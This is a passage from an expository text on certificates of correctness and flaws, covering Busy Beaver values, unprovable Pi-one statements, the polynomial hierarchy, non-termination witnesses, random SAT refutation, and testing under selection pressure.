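We could add the statement about one particular string as an axiom, but the program that searches for proofs would then have to contain that string. This would make the program longer and raise the L at which the argument applies. Stronger theories raise this limit but do not remove it.

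For small L, a proof may exist, but it must show what every shorter program prints, including those that run for a long time. Some of these programs never halt, and the proof must show that for each one.

### How the fifth Busy Beaver value was proved

The Busy Beaver value BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. If we knew BB(n), we could decide whether any such machine halts by running it for that many steps. No program can therefore calculate BB(n) for every n, but researchers can still determine individual values.

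*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that proving BB(n) = B requires showing that one n-state machine halts after exactly B steps and that every other n-state machine either halts within B steps or never halts. For five states, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the right machine by 1989. Anyone can check that it halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps. It took until 2024 to prove that no other five-state machine halts later.

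Even for four states, the second part had been hard to check. Allen Brady's 1983 proof that BB(4) = 107 relied on studying long printouts for the remaining machines. Blanchard and colleagues quote him as having determined "to the author's satisfaction that none of these machines will ever stop". A later attempt at five states depended on about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal code.

There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the instruction table of a five-state machine. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to the 181,385,789 machines already mentioned by filling in an instruction only when the machine first needed it, and by leaving out copies that merely rename the states. Machines that never halt required several kinds of certificate:

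| Kind of machine | What certifies that it never halts |
|---|---|
| It repeats the same pattern of steps | Two points in the run from which the machine behaves identically |
| Its behaviour stays within a simple set of configurations | An inductive invariant that describes the set and excludes every halting configuration |
| One of 13 exceptional machines | An individual mathematical proof |

A configuration consists of the machine's state, the contents of its tape and its position on the tape. One method of finding invariants, which Georgi Georgiev introduced in an earlier attempt, settled more than 99.87 percent of the machines that do not simply loop.

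Coq generated the machines, ran the programs that classify them and checked that those programs were correct. The first version took about 13 hours on a laptop, and a later one about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The proof has 27,274 lines, not counting imported proofs for some of the exceptional machines. A reader who trusts Coq needs to inspect only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that volunteers also completed a translation into Lean in July 2026, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude.

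### Machines with six states

Even when a six-state Turing machine halts, running it may not be a practical way to show this. The current record holder takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps to halt. This number is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could carry out so many steps, so researchers prove rules that let them skip ahead.

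"This machine never halts" is therefore a false Pi-one statement. The machine's instructions fit on one line, but the statement's smallest counterexample is a number too long to write out in ordinary digits. The certificate that the machine halts is a proof about the skipped steps.

No one has proved that Antihydra, the six-state machine introduced earlier, halts or that it runs forever. A counter starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number in the machine's sequence (8, 12, 18, 27, 40, …) and falls by 1 for each odd one, so it goes to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and so on. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1.

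If odd and even numbers appeared like heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. The probability p(n) of ever falling from n to −1 would satisfy

p(n) = ½p(n − 1) + ½p(n + 2),

because the next step leads to n − 1 or n + 2 with equal probability. The relevant solution is p(n) = rⁿ⁺¹, where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports that after 2³⁸ steps of the sequence, the counter was above 2³⁷. This puts the estimated chance of halting below one in 10 to the power of 28 billion, far lower than the earlier estimate.

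But every number in the sequence follows from the first, and nobody has proved that the even and odd numbers are distributed like coin tosses. Related questions about the powers of 3/2 have been open for decades. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does. The calculation is strong evidence that Antihydra runs forever, but a checker can't use it to rule out the machine halting much later.

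### The smallest machine known to escape ZF

A Turing machine can list all proofs in ZF and halt if one of them proves 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that. If the machine has n states, ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) either. A proof of that value would let ZF prove that the machine is still running after BB(n) steps and therefore never halts, which would prove that ZF is consistent.

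Researchers have been reducing the number of states such a machine needs. In May 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson's first explicit machine whose halting is independent of ZF had 7,910 states. It searched for a counterexample to a different statement, and its independence rests on a claim without a published proof. The record had fallen to 432 states by August 2025. In October 2026 it fell four times in ten days, to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, with Vladimir Reshetnikov reaching 215 on 21 October. BusyBeaverWiki is a community wiki, but the page links to a formal proof in Rocq (formerly Coq).

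Other Pi-one statements need fewer states, and Blanchard and colleagues list several examples. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) mentions a September 2026 preprint that reduces the number of states for the Riemann hypothesis from 744 to 120.

| The machine never halts if and only if | States |
|---|---|
| A certain conjecture by Paul Erdős is true | 15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture is true | 25 |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 120, according to the preprint |
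| ZF is consistent | 215 |

The proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870 uses only methods available in ZF, so the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) is at least 6. It is at most 215, a bound that comes from the most compact encoding of ZF found so far, and Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20. ZF may also be unable to settle whether some machines with fewer than 215 states halt, and it may still settle the question for particular machines with more.

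### From no proof to long proofs

An unprovable statement can have bounded versions that are provable. Let Con(T, n) be the statement "no proof of a contradiction in T has at most n symbols". If T is consistent, it can prove each of these statements by listing all strings of up to n symbols and checking that none is such a proof. The number of strings grows exponentially with n.

In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák showed that, for a wide range of theories, T has a much shorter proof of Con(T, n), with a number of symbols polynomial in n. The proof uses the fact that n symbols leave room only for formulas of limited complexity, for which T can define truth, so it doesn't have to go through the strings one by one. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also independently proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols when n is large.

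The length of the proof relative to the statement depends on how we write n. In binary, n takes only about log₂ n bits, so the statement for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needs about a thousand bits for the number, while its proof needs at least 2^(1000ε) symbols. This exponential lower bound does not depend on any unproved conjecture. But it does not show that NP differs from coNP, because a counterexample, which would be a contradiction derived in up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, could also be exponentially long.

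Whether Con(T, n) holds becomes a coNP question if we write n as a row of n ones, so that a proof of n symbols counts as short. T then has short proofs of Con(T, n) for every n. It is not known whether some consistent theory S has short proofs of Con(T, n) for every consistent theory T. If NP = coNP, such an S exists. Some proof system then has short proofs of all tautologies, and S can take as an axiom that this system never proves a falsehood. For each n, S can prove Con(T, n) by checking a short proof of the tautology that expresses it, then applying the axiom. Showing that no such S exists would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP.

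Adding an axiom can make proofs much shorter. If we add "T is consistent" to T, we can prove Con(T, n) in little more than a line, because if no proof of a contradiction exists, then none has at most n symbols. This proof takes about log₂ n symbols, compared with at least n^ε in T alone.

Gödel had announced a more general speed-up theorem in 1936, for theories that also cover sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later proved a version for adding a single axiom. If a statement F is not provable in T, no computable function limits how much adding F to T can shorten proofs of statements that T could already prove.

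Suppose such an f existed, so that a proof of length m using F could always be replaced with a proof in T of length at most f(m). For any sentence φ, the statement "F or φ" has a very short proof from F. So if T can prove "F or φ", it has a proof whose length we can bound in advance, and a computer can check every candidate up to that length. T proves "F or φ" exactly when φ follows from T together with "not F", so this search would decide which sentences follow from that theory. But the theory is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, and no program can decide what follows from such a theory.

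Adding the axiom "T is consistent" is safe if T is consistent, and anyone who relies on proofs in T already hopes that it is. But the axiom is itself a Pi-one statement that T cannot prove, and no finite search for contradictions can confirm it.

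## Flaws that have no short counterexample

A single number can refute a Pi-one statement because a computer can check that the statement fails for that number. But some correctness claims have requirements that no known method can check quickly, even for a single case. Certifying a flaw may then be as hard as certifying correctness.

### A response to every request

A delivery company with 100 customers promises that a van can visit any 50 of them in a round trip of at most 400 kilometres. This claim has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where x is a set of 50 customers, y is a tour, and R(x, y) means that the tour visits all of them within the limit. Logicians call the switch from "for every" to "there is" an alternation of quantifiers.

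Suppose a flaw is a set of 50 customers without a short enough tour. The list of names is short, but to confirm the flaw, a checker also needs proof that all of the roughly 3 × 10⁶² possible tours are too long. Nobody has found short certificates for such claims in general.

Correctness can be easier to certify than a flaw. Suppose the promise is that a van can visit any 50 of 100 customers within 400 kilometres. If the van always takes the shortest roads, skipping a stop never lengthens the trip, so a single tour of all 100 customers that is at most 400 kilometres long certifies the promise for all of the about 10²⁹ possible sets of 50.

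Other flaws of this form do have short certificates. Suppose the hospital ward with four nurses and four shifts promises that, whichever nurse is absent, the other three can each work a different shift. The promise fails when Ana is absent, because Ben, Cal and Dee can work only on Monday and Tuesday. Those two days are a vertex cover, which certifies that at most two of them can work different shifts. By König's theorem, every flaw in such a promise has a certificate of this kind.

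### The polynomial hierarchy

The polynomial hierarchy classifies questions by their alternations. NP and coNP are its first level, and the second level consists of two classes:

- Σ₂ᴾ contains the questions "is there an x such that, for every y, R(x, y) holds?"
- Π₂ᴾ contains the questions "is there, for every x, a y such that R(x, y) holds?"

In both cases x and y must be short, and a computer must be able to test R in polynomial time. Each further alternation adds a level, and PSPACE covers questions with no fixed limit on the number of alternations. Whether the delivery company can keep its promise is a Π₂ᴾ question, and whether the promise has a flaw is a Σ₂ᴾ question.

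All flaws in claims of the Π₂ᴾ form, "for every x, some y satisfies R(x, y)", have short certificates if and only if NP = coNP. If NP = coNP, then "no y works for this x" has a short certificate, which we can attach to x. For the converse, consider claims in which R ignores x. Such a claim is true if some y works and flawed if none does. Every coNP claim can be written as "no y works", so short certificates for all these flaws would give short certificates for every coNP claim, and NP would equal coNP.

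Short certificates of correctness for all true Π₂ᴾ claims would also require NP = coNP, because a coNP claim is a Π₂ᴾ claim that ignores y. So if NP differs from coNP, neither true nor false Π₂ᴾ claims always have short certificates.

The asymmetry returns if the checker has a perfect SAT solver. The checker can then confirm a flaw in the delivery company's promise by running the solver on the 50 names and finding that no short enough tour exists. If correctness also always had short certificates that this checker could verify, Σ₂ᴾ would equal Π₂ᴾ and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider unlikely.

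A certificate of correctness could be a rule that computes an adequate response to each request x. The checker then only has to confirm that the rule works for every x, which is a coNP claim. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that if satisfiability had polynomial-size circuits, short rules like this would always exist, and the hierarchy would again collapse to its second level.

### The smallest circuit

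Suppose someone claims that no circuit with fewer than three gates computes "(a and b) or (a and c)". The two-gate circuit for "a and (b or c)" refutes this, but only if it gives the correct output on all eight inputs. In general, the claim that a circuit is the smallest possible means that every smaller circuit differs from it on at least one input, so a flaw is a smaller circuit that matches the original on every input.

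Checking that two circuits agree on every input is a coNP task, and Liew's theorem shows how long a resolution proof of that agreement can be. A smaller circuit that differs from the original on even one input does not refute the claim that the original is minimal.

Minimality is sometimes easy to certify. The function "a and (b or c)" depends on all three inputs, and a two-input gate takes only two, so any circuit of two-input gates that computes the function needs at least two gates. Similarly, the circuit with 63 "exclusive or" gates that tests whether 64 bits contain an even number of ones is as small as possible, because 62 two-input gates can connect at most 63 inputs to one output.

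The best-understood version of the problem concerns formulas, which are circuits in which each gate feeds at most one other. The task is to decide whether a given formula is equivalent to one with at most k occurrences of variables. This is hard even when k = 0. If ψ is any formula and z is a new variable, "ψ and z" is false whenever z is false, so it is equivalent to a formula without variables exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable. Short certificates for every formula that can be shortened would therefore imply NP = coNP.

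In 1979 Michael Garey and David Johnson listed the exact complexity of this problem as open. Christopher Umans later proved that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for formulas that are an "or" of "and" terms. In 2008 David Buchfuhrer and Umans proved the same for formulas in general, but their method translates one Σ₂ᴾ question into several questions about formula size. *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) translates it into a single question with the same answer. According to the preprint, the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1 discovered the proof. None of these results covers circuits in which a gate can feed several others.

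Jaakkola starts from another Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem. Every assignment satisfies at least one of the formulas θ₁, …, θₙ, and the question is whether some k of them are enough to cover all assignments. The reduction adds new variables p₁, …, pₙ, q and r and builds the formula

φ = δ or (r and (not q or η)).

Here η means that at least one pᵢ is false, and δ means that η holds and that pᵢ and θᵢ are both true for some i.

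Written out, η mentions all n of the p variables. If k of the θ formulas cover every assignment, the η in the brackets can be replaced with "at least one of the k corresponding pᵢ is false". The bracketed η matters only when δ is false. If η is true and δ is false, no pᵢ is true together with its θᵢ. But one of the k chosen θᵢ is true, so its pᵢ must be false.

Conversely, suppose the brackets mention only k of the p variables, and the corresponding θ formulas are all false under some assignment. We set q and those k variables to true and the other p variables to false. Since η is true and δ is false, φ has the same value as r. If we then set the remaining p variables to true, φ becomes false whatever the value of r. The brackets do not mention the variables we changed, so they cannot produce this difference.

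Jaakkola rules out short formulas of other shapes by replacing q, r and each pᵢ with an "and" of many new variables, so that every extra occurrence makes the formula much longer. Jaakkola is interested in the problem because of explainable AI. If a formula describes how a classifier behaves, a smallest equivalent formula is the shortest explanation that is right for every input.

### Programs that run forever

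The claim that a program halts on every input also has an alternation: for every input there is a number of steps after which the program stops. This number can be arbitrarily large, so the claim is outside the polynomial hierarchy.

One flaw with no short counterexample is an input on which the program runs forever. No finite run can display this behavior, and like other Pi-one statements, "the program never halts on this input" may be true but have no proof.

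Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give a general account of the difference between this flaw and a wrong output. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such runs, and they distinguish two kinds:

- A safety property forbids something bad. Every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property.
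- A liveness property requires something good to happen. Every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

"The counter never shows 7" is a safety property, since a run that reaches 7 has already failed. "The program halts" is a liveness property. The requirement that a process make progress infinitely often is also a liveness property, although no point in a run completes it.

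Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For instance, "the program halts with the right answer" combines "it never halts with a wrong answer" and "it halts". For any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run that is in P or outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in S but outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, but S is already the smallest.

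Under the definition of liveness, any sequence of states counts as a continuation, even one the program cannot produce. Someone who reads the program may be able to show that no continuation it can produce ever halts.

### Lassos and recurrent sets

Suppose a program adds 2 to the four-bit counter at each step and stops only when the counter shows 7. The program repeats the same eight states forever. A record of these states is a certificate called a lasso, which consists of a finite beginning followed by a finite loop. In this example, the beginning is empty.

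*Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) notes that only an infinite path can explain non-termination. A lasso is a finite description of such a path. A program with a fixed amount of memory that runs forever must repeat a state, so it always has a lasso. However, the loop can be exponentially long, as in a 64-bit version of the counter.

If numbers can grow without limit, there may be no lasso. For example, a loop that starts with x = 1 and adds 1 to x while x is positive runs forever but never returns to an earlier state. *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* (2021) notes that finite lassos are not enough in general.

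A recurrent set, also called a recurrence set, covers both examples. *Termination analysis with interpolation-based transition invariant generation* (2026) defines it by two conditions:

- Every state in the set has a next state that is also in the set.
- The set contains at least one initial state.

If we treat 7 as a state with no next state, "the value is even" describes a recurrent set for the counter, whatever the number of bits. "x is positive" does the same for the other loop. If each state has only one possible next state, a recurrent set works like an inductive invariant for runs that start inside it. "The value is even" certifies the claim that the counter never shows 7, and so disproves the claim that the program halts.

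If a program may choose between several next states, the first condition itself alternates quantifiers, because every state in the set must have a suitable next state. *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* mentions a method based on closed recurrence sets, which no step can leave. The checker must still consider every state in such a set, but it doesn't have to work out which next state to choose.

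*Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) points out that a program has a recurrent set exactly when it can run forever, because all the states on its infinite runs form one. This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem, because a recurrent set may have no description from which a computer can confirm the two conditions.

Competition organisers have only recently standardised certificates of non-termination. In *Non-termination Witnesses and Their Validation*, Ádám, Ayaziová and colleagues (2025) observed that no format for these witnesses had a clear meaning, so they extended an existing format to provide one. At SV-COMP 2026, verifiers could use format 2.1 to report that a C program may run forever. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes such a witness as a lasso, assuming the program has finitely many states. The validator must itself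 establish that the loop can repeat. Beyer and Strejček report that the competition also added 17 handcrafted non-termination witnesses to test validators.

Termination can have a finite certificate even if the program has infinitely many possible inputs. One such certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to each state so that every step lowers it. Since a sequence of natural numbers cannot decrease forever, the program must halt.

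A transition invariant is more flexible. It is a relation that holds between each state and every later state of a run. Suppose each step of a loop either lowers x by 1 and sets y to any positive number, or lowers y by 1 and leaves x unchanged. The loop stops when x or y reaches 0. No natural-number ranking function works, because the first kind of step can make y arbitrarily large. But for any two states in a run, x or y is lower in the later one. By Ramsey's theorem, an infinite run would contain an infinite sequence of states in which the same variable always falls, which is impossible for positive whole numbers.

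*Transition Invariants Revisited* (2026) added these certificates to format 2.1, and SV-COMP plans to make checking them mandatory from 2027.

### Secrecy and sets of runs

A program receives a public number and a secret bit, and its output must not depend on the secret. Given the number 5 and secret bit 1, it prints 1. This run alone does not prove a leak, because a program that always prints 1 would do the same. If the program prints 0 when given the number 5 and secret bit 0, the two runs together prove that it leaks the secret.

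*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of runs. A hyperproperty is k-safety if k or fewer runs are always enough to expose a violation. To verify it, we can run k copies of the system side by side and treat any forbidden combination as a bad state. For the secret bit, a state is bad if two copies with the same public input have printed different values. An inductive invariant for the pair can then certify secrecy.

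Some violations take many runs to demonstrate. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all of them can reconstruct it. If each run reveals at most one share, exposing the leak takes k runs. Clarkson and Schneider also consider the requirement that a system never reveal all the shares of a secret, however many there are. Any violation of this requirement can be exposed with finitely many runs, but no fixed number is enough for all of them.

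For other requirements, no collection of runs shows the flaw. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a system that may print 0, 1 or the secret bit. It meets the requirement that the possible outputs not depend on the secret, because they are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer changes the system so that it always prints the secret bit, it violates the requirement. But every run of the changed system is also a run of the original, so runs alone cannot prove the flaw. A certificate must also show that some outputs never occur, such as 1 when the secret bit is 0.

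Similarly, observing slow runs does not prove that a system exceeds a one-second limit on its mean response time over all runs. However slow those runs are, enough fast runs could bring the mean below the limit.

### Counter-strategies

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Someone claims that taking two stones first guarantees a win. A single lost game does not refute this claim, because the first player may have made a mistake later. Refuting it requires a counter-strategy that wins however the first player continues.

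In this game, the counter-strategy is a short rule: always leave a multiple of four stones. The opponent takes three of the remaining 19 stones, leaving 16, and from then on answers each move of k stones by taking 4 − k.

If the first player had written down a complete strategy, one lost game would refute it. Refutation is harder when the claim is only that some winning strategy exists, for example after a particular opening move. A table of the second player's replies could refute that claim, but the table can be enormous. If the first player has ten choices at each of the next 20 moves, it would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of choices.

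For many games with polynomially many moves, deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete. If every losing opening could be beaten by a short, fast rule for choosing replies, an opening would lose exactly when some such rule wins against every sequence of moves. PSPACE would then equal Σ₂ᴾ. Interactive proofs can certify that an opening loses, or that it doesn't, without writing out the strategy.

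The following table compares the certificates for different forms of claim. Certificates in the middle columns may be long unless they are marked as short.

| Form of the claim | Certificate of a flaw | Certificate of correctness | Class of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every x, R(x): a network sorts every input | One input, always short | A proof covering all inputs | coNP-complete |
| For every pair of runs: the output of a polynomial-time program does not depend on a secret | Two runs, always short | An inductive invariant for two copies, with proofs of its conditions | coNP-complete |
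| For every x there is a y: every smaller formula differs from this one on some input | A smaller formula and a proof that it is equivalent | A proof that every smaller formula differs somewhere | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Many alternations: an opening move guarantees a win | A counter-strategy | A winning strategy | PSPACE-complete for many games |
| For every input there is a number of steps: a program always halts | An input and a recurrent set, if someone can describe it and prove its conditions | A ranking function or transition invariant, if someone can describe it and prove its conditions | Undecidable; a computer cannot always confirm either answer |

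## Worst-case hardness and typical instances

Certifying sorting networks is coNP-hard, but this hardness applies to families of networks, so a particular network can still be easy to certify. For instance, a network that works like bubble sort has a short correctness proof for any number of wires. The first pass brings the largest value to the last wire, the second pass brings the next largest to the wire before it, and so on.

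Even if NP ≠ coNP, the networks that are hard to certify could be rare or common. Researchers in average-case complexity study this kind of question using instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, it is a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average.

### Industrial formulas

Much of the evidence that hard instances are rare in practice comes from the success of SAT solvers on the large industrial formulas that Nordström describes. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none is complete.

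In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman suggested that industrial formulas have small backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, leaves a formula that a simple, fast procedure can solve. In one satisfiable planning formula with almost 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of 12, so trying at most 4,096 combinations of values is enough to solve it. An unsatisfiable formula with a backdoor of that size is just as easy if the procedure can refute the remaining formula for every combination. But a solver isn't given the backdoor in advance, so the backdoor's existence alone doesn't explain the solver's speed.

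Other researchers noticed that the variables in industrial formulas form communities, with most clauses using variables from a single community, and that solvers tend to be faster when this pattern is strong. In 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved that certain random formulas with strong communities still need exponentially long resolution proofs, so the pattern alone does not explain why solvers are fast.

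Low treewidth, meaning that the connections between variables resemble a tree, guarantees fast methods. However, their running time can grow exponentially with the treewidth, so the guarantee is useful only when the treewidth is small.

Some industrial formulas are hard, such as those about multiplication circuits. Engineers also tend to use solvers on the kinds of problem where solvers have worked before, so collections of industrial formulas make industry's problems look easier than they are.

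### Random formulas

To make a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, we pick three variables at random for each clause and negate each one with probability 1/2. A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. For n = 1,000 and m = 6,000 this is below 10⁻⁴⁶, so the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable. For large n, random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.267 clauses per variable.

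This calculation is not a certificate, because it uses only the size of the formula and so gives the same answer for the rare satisfiable formula of that size.

Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all random formulas with a constant number of clauses per variable above this threshold need exponentially long resolution proofs. Beame's course notes give a proof similar to the one for the pigeonhole principle. In almost every such formula, any set of up to r clauses contains more variables than clauses, where r is a fixed fraction of n. Each clause in the set can then be matched to its own variable, which can be set to satisfy the clause, so no set this small is contradictory. A refutation must therefore combine more than r clauses, and in doing so it must derive a wide clause.

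Adding clauses makes refutation easier. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes a slow decline in difficulty, with no sudden peak at the threshold. The table ignores constant factors.

| Clauses | For a million variables | What researchers have proved about almost all formulas |
|---|---|---|
| A constant times n | Tens of millions, at ten or more per variable | Resolution proofs are exponentially long |
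| n^1.4 | 250 million | Short certificates exist, but no short resolution proofs |
| n^1.5 | 1 billion | A polynomial-time algorithm refutes them |
| n²/log n | About 70 billion | Short resolution proofs exist |

### Certificates at n^1.4 clauses

The second row comes from Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006), in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*. A literal is a variable or a negated variable. Suppose an assignment satisfies every clause, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the fractions of clauses with one, two and three true literals. In almost every random formula of this size, two conditions hold up to small errors:

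- Each variable occurs about as often with a negation as without one. About half of all literals are therefore true, so a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ ≈ 1.5.
- No assignment gives many more than three quarters of the clauses both a true and a false literal, so a₁ + a₂ is at most about 0.75. A checker can confirm this by calculating the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the formula.

Since the three fractions add up to 1, a₃ is at least about 1/4. Subtracting a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 from the first condition gives a₂ ≈ 1/2 − 2a₃, so a₂ must be close to 0. Nearly every clause must therefore have an odd number of true literals.

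The certificate lists many small groups of clauses that cannot all have an odd number, such as

(a or b or c), (a or d or e), (b or d or f), (c or e or not f).

Each variable occurs twice, so without the "not" the group would have an even number of true literals. The "not" makes the total odd. If all four clauses had an odd number of true literals, the total would be even, so at least one clause has an even number. With enough groups that don't overlap too much, more clauses have an even number of true literals than a satisfying assignment allows.

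Each group has about n^0.2 clauses. Checking the list takes polynomial time, but Feige and colleagues' method for finding it takes 2^(O(n^0.2 log n)) steps. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) showed that Frege systems can express the argument in polynomially many symbols. Random formulas that are hard to certify in resolution are thus easy to certify in a stronger system.

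Such certificates may exist for much smaller formulas. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses methods from statistical physics to argue, without a rigorous proof, that they exist above about 19 clauses per variable.

Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar extended the result to formulas that are only slightly random in *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (2021). They start with any formula, however hard, and negate each literal with a small probability, such as 1 percent. At about n^1.4 clauses, almost every resulting formula has a short certificate. They take this as a sign that worst-case hardness comes from "islands of pathology" surrounded by easier formulas.

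Their result does not explain why solvers succeed in industry, where formulas usually have far fewer clauses per variable. Changing negations also changes the claim, so a buyer cannot learn whether a particular circuit is correct from a certificate for a randomly altered version of it.

### Feige's hypothesis

In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and Cn clauses, where C is a large constant. The algorithm must never declare a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) notes that without this condition, an algorithm could answer "unsatisfiable" every time and almost always be right. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) states the conjecture for strong refutations, which prove that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

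Experts disagree about whether the hypothesis is true, according to *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*. In its favour, Guruswami and colleagues observe that all known efficient refutation algorithms can be seen as versions of one method, sum-of-squares. Researchers have proved that this method fails on random 3-SAT with far fewer than n^1.5 clauses, but a different method might succeed.

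The quantum counterpart of the hypothesis is false. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, give an algorithm for ordinary computers that refutes random quantum formulas with a large constant number of constraints per variable. The algorithm relies on quantum constraints not commuting, meaning that the order in which they act matters. It does not carry over to ordinary clauses because they commute.

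The new algorithms that refute ETH leave the hypothesis open, because they still take more than polynomial time.

Feige's hypothesis is about algorithms that work without certificates, so short certificates could exist even if it is true. Other assumptions rule out short certificates for most instances. A function that expands 100 bits into 200 has at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among 2²⁰⁰ strings, so a random 200-bit string is almost certainly not an output, but it may be hard to certify that a particular string is not one. A family of such functions is called a demi-bits generator if no checker has short certificates for more than a small fraction of the strings that are not outputs.

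Nobody has proved that demi-bits generators exist. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) show in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* that if one does, keeping only a random selection of its output bits gives, with constant probability, a function for which a given proof system has no short proof that any particular string lies outside the range.

A "typical" formula is therefore only well defined once a distribution is specified. It could be an industrial formula, a random one with 5n clauses, or a random one with n^1.5 clauses. Whether it has a short certificate, and whether anyone can find it, depends on the choice.

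### Accepting rare flaws

Instead of asking for no flaws, a buyer can settle for flaws on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Random tests are enough for this. If more than a fraction ε of inputs reveal a flaw, the probability that N independent tests all pass is less than

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

We need N = ln(1/δ)/ε tests to keep the probability below δ that a network with too many flaws would pass. For ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/1,000,000, that is 13,816 tests, whether the network has a hundred wires or a thousand. δ is not the probability that an approved network has too many flaws.

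Ruling out a single-exception network on a hundred wires this way would require ε below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and by the formula that would take more tests than there are inputs.

This matters when one failure is disastrous. Suppose a controller fails catastrophically on one input in a billion. The chance that 13,816 tests reveal the fault is about one in 72,000. If the controller then handles a billion random inputs, it has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once.

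The bound also holds only if real inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker who knows the bad input can send it every time. Even without an attacker, people often know the distribution of real inputs only through a large sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, gives ChatGPT's inputs as an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

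### Selection against a checker

The producer of an item can change the distribution too. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a producer's designs is sound, and that a check accepts every sound design and 1 in 1,000 of the flawed ones. Then about 9 percent of the accepted designs are flawed.

Now the producer gets up to 1,000 attempts at each design. A flawed design stays flawed, but each new version has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of passing. About 63 percent of the flawed designs eventually pass, and more than 98 percent of the accepted designs are flawed. The check is still as accurate on each version as before. A search or training process that rewards passing has the same effect, even if the producer intends no deception.

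If a checker never accepts a false claim, a producer cannot get one accepted by selecting among many attempts. Random testing remains fairly reliable under selection if the buyer draws new inputs for each version. To allow for 1,000 attempts, we replace δ with δ/1,000, which raises the number of tests only from 13,816 to 20,724. A fixed list of tests gives no such protection, because the producer can fit the design to the list. Even with new inputs, selection favours designs whose flaws are too rare for the tests to find. Results in cryptography show that, under standard assumptions, flaws can be hidden from every efficient test.

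Selection can also work in the buyer's favour. A buyer who rejects everything without a valid certificate gives the producer a reason to avoid designs that are hard to certify. The worst-case theorems do not rule this out, because the producer never has to certify an arbitrary design.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, there should be an explanation. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about short certificates.

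The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the claim that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that some polynomial-time checker, which reads C and an advice string, meets two conditions:

- Whenever P(C) is true, an advice string of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
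- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such string does.

Random circuits almost never satisfy P. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so we expect 2ⁿ flaws. The probability of having none is about

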